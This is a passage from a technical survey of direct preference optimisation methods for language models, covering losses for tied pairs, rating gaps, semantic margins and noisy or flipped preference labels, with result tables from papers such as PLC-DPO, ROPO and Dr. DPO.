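In the version published at NeurIPS in 2025, Chen and colleagues report improvements over DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning. The ties in mathematics are more reliable than those in translation because a program can establish them by checking the final answers. According to Chen's slides for the conference, each mathematical tie is a random pair of solutions to a school-level problem for which all eight sampled solutions were correct.

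### The same model with real tie labels

TODO (tie-rank oriented direct preference optimisation) uses a three-outcome model that is mathematically identical to Rao and Kupper's, so its loss is the DPO-RK loss. Guo and colleagues set α to 0.5, which gives two equally good answers a 24% chance of a tie. They trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, of which 0% to 30% were ties. A pair counted as a tie if both answers had the same GPT-4 score. The table gives results for the Mistral model. The benchmark average covers six tests of knowledge and reasoning, and was 69.3 before preference training.

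| Share of ties | MT-Bench, DPO | MT-Bench, TODO | Benchmark average, DPO | Benchmark average, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 | 66.2 | 71.0 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 | 70.6 | 71.1 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 | 70.8 | 71.2 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 | 65.6 | 67.4 |

TODO did better than DPO in every row, but its largest leads came when the data had no ties. Without ties, TODO is DPO with a constant margin, a change that Hong and colleagues also found helpful. On MT-Bench, each increase in the share of ties lowered the Mistral model's score under both losses. Llama 3 scored highest on MT-Bench with TODO and 20% ties, at 6.91 compared with 6.74 for TODO without ties.

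Chatbot Arena is a better test, because its ties are human votes. When ties made up 17% of the training pairs, DPO's accuracy on test pairs fell from 77.5% to 76.3%, while TODO's accuracy rose from 76.8% to 78.5% at α = 0.1. TODO gained only 0.3 points at α = 0.5 and lost 0.9 points at α = 0.8, so the benefit of ties depends on the tie parameter α. Training diverged on three of the four datasets at α = 1.2, although Chen and colleagues trained successfully at 1.10 with other models and settings.

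TODO's loss for a tie depends only on the margin, and its gradient vanishes when the margin is zero, so a tie can stop the policy from favouring one answer but can't make both more likely. The loss therefore doesn't support Guo and colleagues' suggestion that TODO learns from the content of both tied answers at once.

### How much better an answer is

A tie label marks two answers as equally good. Rating each answer also distinguishes a slight improvement from a large one. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the rating gap g, the chosen answer's rating minus the rejected one's, in two main ways.

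Ratings DPO (RDPO) adds the ratings to the reward in the RLHF objective. The same derivation as for DPO then gives the loss

−log σ(m − (β/β₁)·g),

where a smaller β₁ gives the ratings more influence. With many labels, the best margin is the log-odds of the preference plus (β/β₁)·g. If 80% of people prefer an answer, the rating gap is 2 and β/β₁ is ½, the best margin is 1.39 + 1 = 2.39, as if 92% preferred it. For a tie, g is zero and RDPO becomes plain DPO, which still pushes the margin towards infinity when there is only one label.

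Maximum-likelihood RDPO (ML-RDPO) instead treats the rating gap as a noisy measurement of the true reward difference, with variance V. Its loss is

−log σ(m) + (g − m)²/(2V).

The squared term is the distillation loss of Fisch and colleagues, with ratings in place of a reward model's scores. The margin that minimises it is finite for every pair, even a pair with a single label.

| Rating gap g | Best margin, V = 1 | Best margin, V = 10 |
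|---|---|---|
| −1 (rating contradicts the label) | −0.40 | 1.24 |
| 0 (tie) | 0.40 | 1.63 |
| 2 | 2.11 | 2.66 |

If the developer trusts the ratings, so that V is small, a tie that annotators recorded as a win ends with a margin near zero. The less the developer trusts the ratings, the more the recorded label affects the margin.

The theoretical advantage of ratings is greatest when rewards differ widely. When one response is much better than the other, almost everyone prefers it, so preference labels reveal little about the size of the difference. The known error bound for DPO grows exponentially with the largest possible reward, R. If R rises from 2 to 5, keeping the same bound takes about a million times as many labels. Viano and colleagues prove that accurate ratings remove this exponential dependence, and that their guarantee still holds when the ratings have limited noise. They measure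 noise as the average squared difference between the rating gap and the true reward gap, so an error that raises both ratings equally has no effect.

A gap of 2 on a ten-point rating scale needn't equal a gap of 2 in log-odds. In RDPO, β₁ can absorb the difference in scale, but in ML-RDPO, V changes only how much the ratings count, so developers have to rescale the ratings first. The derivation of ML-RDPO also assumes that, for a given pair, the label and the rating gap have independent errors. In datasets such as UltraFeedback, the label and the ratings come from the same GPT-4 scores, so an error in those scores affects both.

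In tests with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, RDPO had the highest average win rate against the starting model and ML-RDPO the second highest, ahead of DPO, IPO and distillation alone. Viano and colleagues chose β₁ and V by trying five values of each on one model and reused them for the other two.

Direct reward distillation and policy optimisation (DRDO) is an earlier method for pairs with non-deterministic preferences. It needs no ratings from annotators. A separate reward model scores both answers, and the training loss combines a distillation term, which trains the policy to reproduce the difference between those scores, with a term based on the preference label. For a near-tie, the distillation target is close to zero regardless of which answer is labelled as preferred. This protection depends on how well the reward model recognises near-ties, which it must learn from labels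 that don't record how close the two answers are.

### Answers that mean nearly the same

A required margin can also depend on how different the two answers are. In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) ask whether a low loss guarantees a correct ranking. They consider two answers so alike that no network of a given kind can score them more than a tiny amount apart. A network that scores them equally has almost the lowest possible loss, but it can still count as ranking the pair wrongly. They conclude that the loss must include a margin.

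The proof is correct, but its practical importance is less clear. Giving two nearly identical answers the same score is usually harmless, and it is correct when they are tied. The assumption also requires a limit on the network's weights, because otherwise the network could magnify any small difference in score. The assumption suits explicit reward models better than DPO's implicit reward, which Razin and colleagues showed can differ sharply between words with the same meaning.

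Mohri and Zhong also argue that a constant margin is harmful for near-synonyms, because it forces the model to score them differently even though they mean almost the same thing. Their structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO) therefore scales the required margin by how much the two answers differ in meaning. On two public preference datasets, it did better than DPO and SimPO, a variant with a constant margin and no reference policy. They report a 58.5% win rate in direct comparisons of generated answers.

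With a logistic loss, reducing the required margin to zero only gives plain DPO for that pair. If two synonyms have a single label preferring one of them, the loss therefore still falls as the reward difference between them grows, without limit. SA-DPO removes the extra pressure that a constant required margin puts on this difference, but it doesn't pull the difference towards zero as a tie label does.

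How much two answers differ in meaning is also an imperfect guide to how much they differ in quality. Two poems on unrelated subjects can be equally good. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for all lowercase and the answers differ by one capital letter, but the preference is clear.

### What annotators have to supply

The methods differ in how much they need beyond ordinary preference labels.

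| Method | Extra information |
|---|---|
| Plain DPO with random or two-way labels on ties | Pairs known or constructed to be about equally good |
| DPO-RK, DPO-D, TODO | A tie label for each tied pair |
| RDPO | A rating gap for every pair |
| ML-RDPO | Rating gaps, which can come from different pairs than the labels |
| DRDO | A separate reward model |
| SA-DPO | A measure of distance in meaning |

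Tie labels are the easiest to collect, since annotators only need a third option. Chen and colleagues observe that most annotation guidelines leave this option out, which forces people to choose a winner and makes their choices look more like the Bradley–Terry model. Ratings are harder for human annotators, who struggle to score consistently, though a language model can supply them cheaply. Some projects collect the information and then discard it, as Anthropic did with its crowdworkers' strengths of preference.

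## Judging each label by the model's own margin

Conservative and robust DPO assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong, and tie losses need someone to mark the ties. Other methods look for bad labels individually, using the pair's current margin m, which DPO already computes. When m is strongly negative, the policy's implicit reward is much higher for the rejected answer than for the preferred one, so either the policy or the label is probably wrong.

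Plain DPO always trains the model towards the labelled preference, and its gradient weight, σ(−m), is largest for pairs where the model most strongly prefers the rejected response. That helps if the label is right, but if the label is flipped, DPO gives the most weight to a mistake. The margin is the same in both cases, so a loss that uses m alone to guard against flipped labels also weakens training on hard pairs with correct labels.

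Suppose the policy ranks 65% of pairs correctly and its mistakes are unrelated to the labelling mistakes. The table shows how often the label is right when it disagrees with the policy's ranking.

| Share of labels flipped | Label is right when the policy disagrees |
|---|---|
| 10% | 83% |
| 20% | 68% |
| 30% | 56% |
| 40% | 45% |

On average, then, the label deserves more trust until the policy becomes more accurate than the labels are.

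### Losses that give suspect pairs less weight

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, propose Dr. DPO, whose loss is

−β′ · log E[σ(m)^(1/β′)],

where the average runs over the training pairs. It multiplies each pair's usual weight by σ(m)^(1/β′), divided by the average of that quantity. A smaller β′ makes the loss more suspicious. The name refers to distributionally robust optimisation, which normally trains a model for the least favourable reweighting of its data. Dr. DPO actually uses a favourable reweighting, one that makes the recorded labels look more probable. That makes sense if the improbable labels are wrong.

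Wu and colleagues illustrate the loss with two pairs, one clean and one with a flipped label. The current policy gives the clean pair's label a probability of 90% and the flipped label 37%. At β′ = 0.1, the flipped pair loses almost all its influence. At the recommended β′ = 1, its gradient weight falls only from 0.63 to 0.37, while the clean pair's rises from 0.10 to 0.14, so the flipped pair still has the larger weight.

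ROPO, from Liang and colleagues, adds a second term to the DPO loss, which becomes −log σ(m) + α·σ(−m) up to a constant factor. The gradient weight on each pair is then proportional to σ(−m)·(1 + α·σ(m)). With their usual α of 14, this weight peaks near m = 0 and falls to about a quarter of its maximum for very negative margins.

RE-PO, another 2026 method, estimates the probability that each label is correct and uses it to weight the recorded and reversed directions, according to Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*. In the simplest version of this idea, with a known flip rate ε, Bayes' rule gives the probability as

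(1 − ε)·σ(m) / [(1 − ε)·σ(m) + ε·σ(−m)].

At ε = 0.1, a label has a 55% chance of being correct when m = −2 and a 6% chance when m = −5. Weighting the two directions by these probabilities gives the same gradient as the likelihood with flips in the section on known error rates. That gradient never pushes against the recorded label while ε is below one half. When the label is almost certainly wrong, the policy already favours the other answer so strongly that the two pushes nearly cancel.

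The table gives each pair's weight relative to a pair with a margin of zero.

| Margin m | DPO | Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | ROPO, α = 14 | Bayes' rule, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1.99 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| −2 | 1.76 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 1.07 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Dr. DPO and ROPO gain this protection but lose information about how strong a preference is. At β′ = 1, Dr. DPO trains the policy to maximise the average σ(m), as does ROPO's extra term. If 60% of many labels favour an answer, the average is highest when σ(m) is 1, so the best margin is infinite. Plain DPO would fit a margin of 0.41, and ROPO's full loss fits about 2.0. Liang and colleagues prove that random flips can't change the optimum of their extra term, because it depends only on which answer has the majority. For the same reason, the optimum is the same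 for a 60% preference as for a 99% one, and the term treats sincere minority votes as errors. They keep some of the DPO loss partly to reduce this effect.

γ-PO changes the weights much less. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, use the loss −log σ(m − γ), with a separate target γ for each pair. They choose the targets by minimising the same loss, which lowers γ most for pairs with small margins, and add a penalty that keeps the targets similar. As a result, γ rises with m along an S-shaped curve within a limited range. Lowering γ from 0.5 to 0.3 for a pair with m = −2 reduces its weight only from 0.92 to 0.91. γ-PO therefore affects ambiguous pairs more than badly ranked ones.

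Sun and colleagues interpret this as automatic label smoothing. However, their formula gives negative smoothing for a correctly ranked pair whose target is below the default. The formula matches the values of the two losses, but training depends on their gradients.

The experiments also don't suggest that γ-PO works mainly by resisting flipped labels, since its gain was largest on the original data. Adding it to SimPO with a Mistral model raised the average benchmark score by 2.1 points on that data, from 26.9 to 29.0, compared with 1.4 points when 10% of labels were flipped and 1.6 when 20% were flipped.

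### Removing the suspects

ROPO also deletes data, alternating between training the policy and removing the pairs with the highest losses, usually 20% of the dataset. To keep using the prompts from deleted pairs, it samples new answers from the policy and pairs them with the two original answers, always marking the original as better. It then adds the candidate pair with the lowest loss.

Both parts of ROPO's loss fall as m rises, so the pairs ROPO deletes are those with the smallest margins. Qi and colleagues' selection method keeps such pairs instead. Both groups report improvements, but Qi and colleagues flipped no labels in their data, whereas ROPO's loss and filtering helped most when 40% of the labels were flipped.

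The table separates ROPO's components for a Mistral model trained on UltraFeedback. It gives win rates against an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003.

| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| ROPO's loss only | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| With filtering | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| With filtering and new pairs | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

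Distrusting hard pairs lost 1.4 points with the original labels but gained 3.7 points when 40% of the labels were flipped. Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part of the method, but with flipped labels, changing the loss contributed more than twice as much as filtering.

Training with ROPO's loss makes the margins more informative. Among the fifth of Reddit summary pairs with the highest ROPO losses, 60% had flipped labels, compared with about 34% with DPO.

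### PLC-DPO: reinforce, reverse or neutralise

Posterior label correction DPO (PLC-DPO), which Cho and colleagues published in August 2026, can reverse a label as well as ignore it. It considers whether each recorded preference is clean, flipped or tied, and mixes the losses for these three cases according to how well each case fits.

The method first standardises the margin, because margins change in size during training:

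z = (m − μ)/s,

where μ and s are running estimates of the mean and standard deviation over recent batches. It then gives each state a score:

- clean: log p_clean + z/0.55
- flipped: log p_flip − z/0.55
- tied: log p_tie − |z|/1.15

The constants p are fixed starting weights, and the numbers 0.55 and 1.15 come from the default settings. Taking exponentials and dividing by their sum turns the scores into three weights, q, that add up to 1. The corrected loss is

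q_clean·ℓ(m) + q_flip·ℓ(−m) + q_tie·log(1 + e^|m|),

where ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) is the DPO loss. The tie loss always equals the larger of the other two losses, so it acts like a label against whichever answer the policy currently favours. Its pull towards zero is at least 0.5 at any margin other than zero, whereas the pull from tie losses such as DPO-D fades as the margin shrinks.

PLC-DPO treats the three weights as constants when it computes an update. Without this stopped gradient, the policy could reduce its loss by changing how it classifies a pair instead of learning from it.

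Two further controls limit early mistakes. The first 7% of training uses plain DPO, since the margins provide little information at that point. After this warm-up, the method blends the corrected loss with the DPO loss. The corrected loss gets a share of up to 85%, multiplied by a confidence score that is 0 when the three weights are equal and 1 when one of them is 100%.

Suppose a pair has a margin of −0.5 when the running mean and standard deviation are both 1, so z is −1.5. Suppose also that the starting weights are 80% clean, 10% flipped and 10% tied.

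| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Weights for clean, flipped, tied | 3%, 95%, 2% |
| Confidence score | 0.94 |
| Share of the corrected loss | 80% |
| Push on the margin, PLC-DPO | −0.14 |
| Push on the margin, plain DPO | +0.62 |

DPO would have pushed the policy firmly towards the recorded preference, whereas PLC-DPO moves it slightly the other way. If the label was correct, this update strengthens the policy's mistaken preference.

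Standardising the margin makes the method discount labels much more readily than Bayes' rule would. With the same starting odds of 8 to 1 that a label is clean rather than flipped, Bayes' rule applied to an unstandardised margin of −0.5 would still give an 83% chance that the label is correct. Cho and colleagues say that their weights are for choosing a training action and aren't calibrated probabilities.

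It also makes every judgement relative to the running mean. If that mean were 2, a pair with a margin of +0.5 would have the same z of −1.5, and PLC-DPO would classify it as flipped even though the margin's sign matches the label. Even in a clean dataset, some pairs always have margins well below the average. Pushing those margins down may still be useful because it restrains the policy's margins.

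The tied state has only a small effect. Its score is highest when z is zero, so with the starting weights above it never receives more than about 11%. In an ablation with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the tied state lowered the average win rate from 59.0% to 57.6%. Removing the flipped state lowered it to 51.6%, and removing the warm-up and confidence control lowered it to 48.9%, below plain DPO.

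### The comparison over 57 cells

Cho and colleagues compared PLC-DPO with five other methods on four preference datasets. Each of the 57 cells in their comparison combines a dataset, a starting model and a benchmark. The scores are average win rates against plain DPO trained on the same data, so 50% means no improvement.

| Method | UltraFeedback | HH-Golden | Nectar | ORPO-mix | All 57 cells | Cells below 50% |
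|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 60.7% | 74.3% | 50.6% | 50.2% | 60.5% | 8 |
| "rDPO" | 45.4% | 78.9% | 49.2% | 48.1% | 55.5% | 33 |
| Dr. DPO | 50.2% | 52.7% | 48.5% | 49.2% | 50.3% | 23 |
| γ-PO | 49.6% | 51.2% | 48.7% | 48.9% | 49.7% | 30 |
| RE-PO | 48.0% | 50.4% | 49.9% | 48.8% | 49.2% | 34 |
| ROPO | 59.6% | 39.0% | 34.6% | 48.9% | 46.7% | 29 |

The five older methods did worse than plain DPO in more than half of their cells. The runner-up ranks second only because of its results on HH-Golden. It is also unclear which method the runner-up was, because Cho and colleagues cite a paper on length bias for "rDPO" instead of Chowdhury and colleagues' robust DPO. The γ-PO paper adds to the confusion by printing the conservative DPO loss under the name rDPO.

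PLC-DPO made its largest gain on HH-Golden, where it won 74% of comparisons. Label correction can't easily explain this, because HH-Golden replaces the original chosen answers with better ones, so few of its labels should be wrong. Restraining DPO's margins may account for more of the gain than finding bad labels does. The method made almost no difference on Nectar and ORPO-mix, which Cho and colleagues also describe as comparatively clean.

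The cells come from only ten trained models per method, each tested on several benchmarks, so the evidence is narrower than it looks from the number of cells. One benchmark, Vicuna, has just 80 prompts. When Cho and colleagues trained plain DPO with three random seeds and compared the results with their reference DPO model, the average win rate on Vicuna was 41%, with a standard deviation of 8 points. A method that scores 45% on that benchmark is therefore not necessarily harmful.

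The results also depend on the judge. The main comparisons used a reward model from the Skywork family. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PLC-DPO scored 76.9% on Vicuna under that judge, but 61.3% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same answers. On 200 AlpacaEval 2 prompts, Claude scored PLC-DPO only a quarter of a point above ROPO.

All the methods used the same learning rate and a β of 0.01, so a log-ratio difference of 10 produces a margin of just 0.1. At margins that small, Dr. DPO weights pairs almost exactly as plain DPO does, so its average of 50.3% is unsurprising. PLC-DPO's standardisation makes it act strongly at any scale. Tuning each method separately, as Gorbatovski and colleagues did, would have been a fairer test. PLC-DPO isn't especially sensitive to its settings, since all 24 variants that Cho and colleagues tried beat DPO, with win rates from 53% to 64%.

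Each paper introducing one of these methods reports the best overall result for its own method. Wu and colleagues found that Dr. DPO beat DPO at every noise level, Sun and colleagues found gains for γ-PO with all four models, and Liang and colleagues found that ROPO won on all three of their datasets. None of these advantages appeared consistently in Cho and colleagues' tests, and PLC-DPO's lead may also shrink when others test it. One of Wu and colleagues' results also looks odd, because Dr. DPO won 61.7% of comparisons with the dataset's chosen answers after training on data with 40% of labels flipped, but only 56.7% after training on the original labels.

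### Whether the routing finds wrong labels

In tests with added flips, PLC-DPO's results fit its purpose better. On Nectar, its average win rate over three benchmarks, against DPO trained on the same labels, rose from 50% on the original data to 57% with 20% of labels flipped and 72% with 30%. ROPO's rose from 26% to 57% and 69%, so it about matched PLC-DPO once labels were flipped but did much worse than DPO on the original data. Part of the rise for both methods comes from DPO getting worse as more labels are flipped. Against a DPO model trained on the original labels, a 1.5-billion-parameter PLC-DPO model trained with 30% of labels flipped still won 62% on Vicuna, compared with 57% for ROPO and 27% to 39% for the other methods.

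To check whether the method reversed the right labels, which win rates don't show, Cho and colleagues report the chance that a random flipped pair gets a higher flip weight than a random untouched pair. Guessing would give 50%. With 20% of labels flipped at random, the method scored 73%, and the average flip weight was 0.47 for the flipped pairs and 0.20 for the rest.

The results were much worse when the flips fell on hard pairs.

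| Share of labels flipped | Flip weight, flipped pairs | Flip weight, other pairs | Chance of ranking them correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.28 | 29% |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.35 | 37% |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.42 | 49% |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.43 | 59% |

With 5% or 10% of labels flipped, PLC-DPO treated the wrong labels as more reliable than the others. One would expect this if the policy tends to rank those pairs wrongly, since a flipped label then agrees with the policy's mistake. The total flip weight rises with the noise rate. Cho and colleagues present this as evidence that the routing responds correctly, but a method can reverse more labels as noise increases and still pick the wrong ones.

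The routing also reflects human disagreement, but only weakly. On MultiPref, the average tie weight was 0.081 for pairs on which annotators agreed, 0.090 for pairs on which they disagreed and 0.100 for pairs that most annotators called a tie. In a dataset where 30% of the pairs were inserted ties with equal original scores, those ties still had an average clean weight of 0.71, compared with 0.79 for the other pairs. PLC-DPO trained on such data still won 68.5% of comparisons with DPO, and RE-PO won 51.6%.

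A method that corrects labels using the policy's own margin can reinforce its own mistakes. An early error lowers the margins of similar pairs, which makes their labels look flipped, and reversing those labels strengthens the error. Since PLC-DPO trained for one pass over the data, this could happen only through generalisation from one pair to another.

Cho and colleagues tested for this in two ways. Lengthening the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training left the detection of random flips unchanged at 73% and raised the average win rate from 71.0% to 73.6%, so early errors hadn't been driving the gains. On 8,000 held-out pairs without added flips, the flip weight predicted where an outside reward model disagreed with the label, ranking 78% of such cases correctly. This is good evidence that the routing reflects more than the policy's own quirks. However, the outside model was the Skywork model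 that also judged the main comparisons, so it offers no independent support for those win rates.

### Learning the weights

All the losses so far use a fixed rule to turn a pair's margin into a weight. In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (July 2026), Qu, Li and Yuan instead train a small network to compute the weight from the pair's margin and the sum of the two answers' implicit rewards.

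Qu and colleagues start from an ideal case. In the earlier example, random flips turn a 90% preference into 82%. DPO recovers the right margin if labels for the better answer count about twice as much as labels for the worse one, because odds of 9 to 1 are about twice odds of 82 to 18. They prove that tuning a weighting function on clean preferences would produce this ratio.

Clean preferences are scarce, so the practical method, PACMR-DPO, uses consistency in their place. It first makes a trial update to the policy with the current weights. It then translates some training prompts into Chinese and back, and checks whether the updated policy prefers the same answer for the reworded prompt. Only pairs on which the policy is at least 60% confident count. The weighting network is trained to produce weights that improve this agreement.

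On Reddit summaries with 20% of labels flipped, the learned weights averaged 0.72 for correct labels and 0.33 for flipped ones. On Anthropic's dialogue data with 40% flipped, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the network barely distinguished correct labels from flipped ones.

In one ablation, Qu and colleagues replaced the network with the fixed weight σ(m). Dr. DPO at β′ = 1 uses the same weight, apart from a factor shared by the whole batch, and the two methods gave almost the same results on summaries. The table gives the share of comparisons won against plain DPO, with ties counted separately.

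| Method | Summaries: 20%, 30%, 40% flipped | Dialogue: 20%, 30%, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | 55%, 61%, 50% | 61%, 61%, 40% |
| Fixed weight σ(m) | 55%, 62%, 49% | 63%, 64%, 38% |
| PACMR-DPO | 62%, 61%, 61% | 65%, 74%, 41% |
| Network trained on clean preferences | 53%, 62%, 63% | 59%, 73%, 39% |

Learning the weights helped in some settings, but using clean preferences to train the network did not generally improve results. Qu and colleagues suggest that a small clean set may not represent the full range of preferences.

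### Weights for single tokens

*PORT* moves the judgement from whole answers to tokens. Zhu and colleagues argue that a wrong answer can contain many harmless words, so a flipped label needn't make every token a bad lesson. At each position, they compare the chosen answer's token with the rejected answer's token. They rank both tokens' probabilities among all tokens in the batch, as fractions F_w and F_l between 0 and 1, and multiply that position's contribution to the margin by

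1.5 · exp(−0.3·(F_l − F_w)).

A position gets less weight when the rejected token is unusually probable. But the two tokens being compared are often unrelated, because the answers' wording soon diverges. The multiplier always lies between 1.11 and 2.03, so it never reduces a token's contribution below its value in plain DPO. When the tokens are equally ranked, PORT is the same as DPO with β raised by 50%.

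That makes PORT's results hard to interpret. On Anthropic's harmlessness data with 40% of labels flipped, PORT had a win rate of 65.9%, compared with 61.8% for Dr. DPO and 53.4% for DPO. On AlpacaFarm with 30% flipped, PORT beat the best filtering method by 2.8 points with Llama 2 7B and trailed it by 0.2 points with Qwen3-4B. A comparison with DPO at the higher β would show how much the token weights contribute.

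Zhu and colleagues' analysis of when to down-weight suspect examples is more widely useful. They show that if labels are flipped at random at a rate ε, down-weighting is sure to help if ε exceeds the average of σ(−m). At the start of training, σ(−m) is 0.5 for every pair, so the condition fails for any flip rate below one half, and down-weighting removes more correct signal than noise. If 20% of labels are flipped and all margins are equal, the condition holds only once m exceeds log 4, or about 1.39. This supports PLC-DPO's warm-up, but the right length for the warm-up depends on the margins and on the flip rate, which developers don't know.

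### When the policy needs an outside check

The policy's margin can expose isolated mistakes because the policy has learned from many similar pairs with correct labels, but it can't expose a mistake that most of those pairs share. Once a policy has learned to favour responses with broken web links from labels like those of Anthropic's crowdworkers, the labels of the few annotators who checked the links appear to be wrong. ROPO would tend to delete those labels, and PLC-DPO to reverse them.

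Consistency checks don't catch mistakes that the model repeats across different wordings of a prompt. A policy that has learned to prefer longer answers will usually prefer them however the prompt is worded, so PACMR-DPO's test would treat the biased preference as reliable. A similar problem arises with subjects that are rare in the data, where a correct label may contradict the implicit reward because that reward often generalises poorly to new answers.

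An outside signal is most valuable on the pairs that a method would reverse. A developer can have careful annotators relabel a random sample of them, or check the answers with a program where that is possible. If 70 of 100 original labels in the sample turn out to be correct, reversing them would do more harm than good, and plain DPO is the better choice for those pairs. A separate reward model is cheaper but may share the original annotators' biases, especially if its training data came from similar people or from the same language model.
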